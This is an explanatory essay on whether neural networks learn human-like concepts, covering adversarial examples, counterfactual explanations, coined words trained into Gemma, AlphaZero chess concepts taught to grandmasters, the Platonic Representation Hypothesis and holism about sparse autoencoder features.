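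Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because there is often more than one way to do a task. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define them, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or a coincidental feature of the dataset, such as the background.

Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which works well even with little new data. Freiesleben argues that this would fail if networks learned only accidents of their first dataset. Successful reuse shows that the learned patterns are general, but not that they match human concepts. For evidence of that match, he turns to TCAV, which can only test concepts that somebody has already supplied. He speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do, though it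 is hard to see how anyone would count them.

Browne and Swift likewise wrote in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that nobody had reliably shown that networks form intelligible intermediate concepts, such as whiskers and paws when recognizing a cat. The Texas experiment has since provided good evidence of one such concept in a language model, but finding some intelligible concepts doesn't show that the rest are intelligible.

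### Patterns people can't see

The best-known evidence for unfamiliar concepts comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, adding imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda made a classifier answer "gibbon". In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that many such errors come from *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse.

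A pattern can be useful to a classifier and invisible to people. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a "sweater" score. Moving every pixel by one brightness step out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to it, but nobody would notice the change. If the weave of real sweaters tends to shift the pixels in the same way, the pattern is a good cue for sweaters, and an attacker can also forge it.

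Freiesleben accepts that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He also cites 2022 work by Bowers and colleagues suggesting that image networks favour complex textures over shapes, and local shapes over the overall outline. So some of these patterns may be ones that people can see but rarely use. He adds that adversarial examples may instead arise because the network gives a familiar concept the wrong weight, for example by letting a gibbon-like texture outweigh the shape of a panda.

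Browne and Swift explain why this matters for anyone who wants an explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed the answer. For an input x, a classifier f and a measure of distance d, it is the solution to

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ f(x).

A counterfactual explanation for a rejected loan application might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. For a photograph, the same calculation produces an adversarial example, which explains nothing to most people. Changing fewer pixels doesn't help, since altering a single pixel is often enough to change a network's answer. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference is whether the quantities that change mean anything to the reader. Rewriting the explanation in terms of hidden units would therefore help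 only if those units had meanings people could grasp.

### Coining words for a model

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They accept that a long enough description in existing English might work, but compare this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. A new word is short, combines with other words (as "house" does in "houseboat"), and doesn't carry the assumptions of an existing one.

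Their method trains a word as follows:

1. Add a new token to a language model's vocabulary. Its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, starts out random or as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Write prompts that use the word, and pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one.
3. Adjust the embedding to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

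In one experiment, researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never met the length requirement on the test instructions when the request used "ensure", but many more of its responses met it with the new word.

Another experiment trained a new word for variety and tested it on guessing a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses, and over 99% within 40. Gemma mostly guessed 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, close to the 2/9, or 22%, it would get by guessing only those two numbers. The new word made the guesses far more varied and greatly increased the chance of success.

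Both experiments taught the model something that people wanted, so they reveal little about the model's own concepts. In a third experiment, the researchers instead had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, which they call "good" with an M, on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma produced text that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The first kind tended to be effusive, and the second included refusals.

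This finding about Gemma's preferences is modest, and the researchers still had to express it in ordinary English. A coined word can refer to a category without misdescribing it, but it doesn't tell anyone what the category is. The training also doesn't show that the model already had the category, since it searches for whatever embedding produces the desired behaviour, much as steering does. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

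In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for a newer Gemma model on single-sentence answers, then asked the model for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack". When they asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Not just any odd adjective seems to have this effect, because "record", a synonym the model suggested in a later test, didn't shorten its answers at all.

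They also tested fuller descriptions, which another model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Across seven concepts, the trained words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, the descriptions 83%, and the first synonyms 25%. This is a good test of whether a description works on the model, but it doesn't measure whether people will understand the description correctly. For example, "lack" does well on the test, but few people who read it as a label would think of brevity.

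### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, avoided words almost entirely. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along worse ones, z⁻, and looked for a direction v such that

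v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

while keeping the sum of the sizes of v's weights as small as possible. They then filtered the directions in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They found positions that exemplified each direction and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept a direction only if the weaker version didn't already know the right moves and learned to find them in the other positions. The requirement that it not know the moves already removed 97.6% of the candidates.
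- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept those that AlphaZero's games always rebuilt better, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining directions. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles based on the same directions, without seeing a label at any stage.

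| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging, but the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less likely to do so. They could have tested it by giving some players AlphaZero puzzles that shared no concept. They ran that comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from unrelated puzzles than from puzzles that shared a concept. Even a clear result with people would show only that the puzzles share something people can learn, not that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the direction.

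The researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. They describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In a puzzle illustrating another concept, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in front of the opposing king and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players know both ideas but rarely combine them this way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. The direction may represent a single idea that people lack, or it may group together several ideas that people already have.

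### Do capable systems arrive at the same concepts?

If networks and people learn from the same world, they may form much the same concepts, and the shortage of words would be a minor problem. AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for this view, since it was trained without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. Many concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, became much easier to predict during training. The relative piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations also approached those in ordinary chess books.

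Human concepts only partly matched what AlphaZero computed. As AlphaZero grew stronger, a standard chess program's measure of threats became easier to predict from its activations, then harder again. When the researchers broke down the activations without using human concepts, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The probes also used positions from human games, where human concepts are most likely to fit. Opening play also varied across four training runs. In one well-known opening, where experts consider two replies about equally good, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90% and the other two gave it 5% to 8%.

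Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if they differ in design or kind of training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

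Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Larger models tend to get higher similarity scores whether or not they have more in common. When the researchers corrected for this using random shuffling, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of activations, but remained in measures of local neighbourhoods. For example, if we find the ten photographs most similar to a picture of a wolf in each of two models, the two sets still overlap more when the models are larger, although how similar each photograph is to the wolf picture differs between the models.

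In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handles reporting the best match among many layers. They consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations. For example, two models could both put huskies next to wolves because both rely on snow in the images.

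Hewitt and colleagues expect any convergence between machine and human concepts to end once machines surpass people, since we can't already have the concepts behind abilities we lack. That doesn't seem to follow, because a program can play better chess by calculating further with familiar concepts. But the evidence for convergence doesn't justify assuming that a given unit has a human name. Models can mostly match in which inputs they represent as similar and still have thousands of categories that no person uses.

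### Meaning in the whole system

Looking for names also means assuming that each part of a network has a meaning of its own. According to *holism*, an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other expressions in the same system. On this view, "snow" could be a misleading label even for a unit that responds perfectly to snow, if the network connects snow with skiing but not with cold.

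Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that language models fit this picture, because they place words with similar meanings close together. The more nearest neighbours a word shares across two models, the more similarly they capture its meaning. This is close to the kind of agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction, so holism doesn't rule out comparing concepts between systems.

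SAE features seem to suggest the opposite, that the meaning of "king" is a sum of independent parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader". Grindrod replies that a part of an activation needn't be a part of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, but they would reveal nothing about what the words mean.

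The features don't look much like basic meanings either. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the most active feature in one small SAE was for "grow", and another marked the ending "-ing". A random sample from a larger SAE included features for air conditioning and aviation regulations. Bigger dictionaries can make features even less basic by replacing separate ones for "blue" and "square" with one for "blue square". Grindrod concludes that features are more like extra words in the network of meanings than like the ingredients of words.

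This is a good argument against treating a list of active features as a definition. Labels can still be useful, since the Texas experiment worked without anyone settling what "Texas" means to the model. But Grindrod's own view requires the features to be countable, and there are infinitely many directions between any two. He answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That relies on human intuition about which meanings are possible, and such intuition is least reliable when a network's concepts are unfamiliar.
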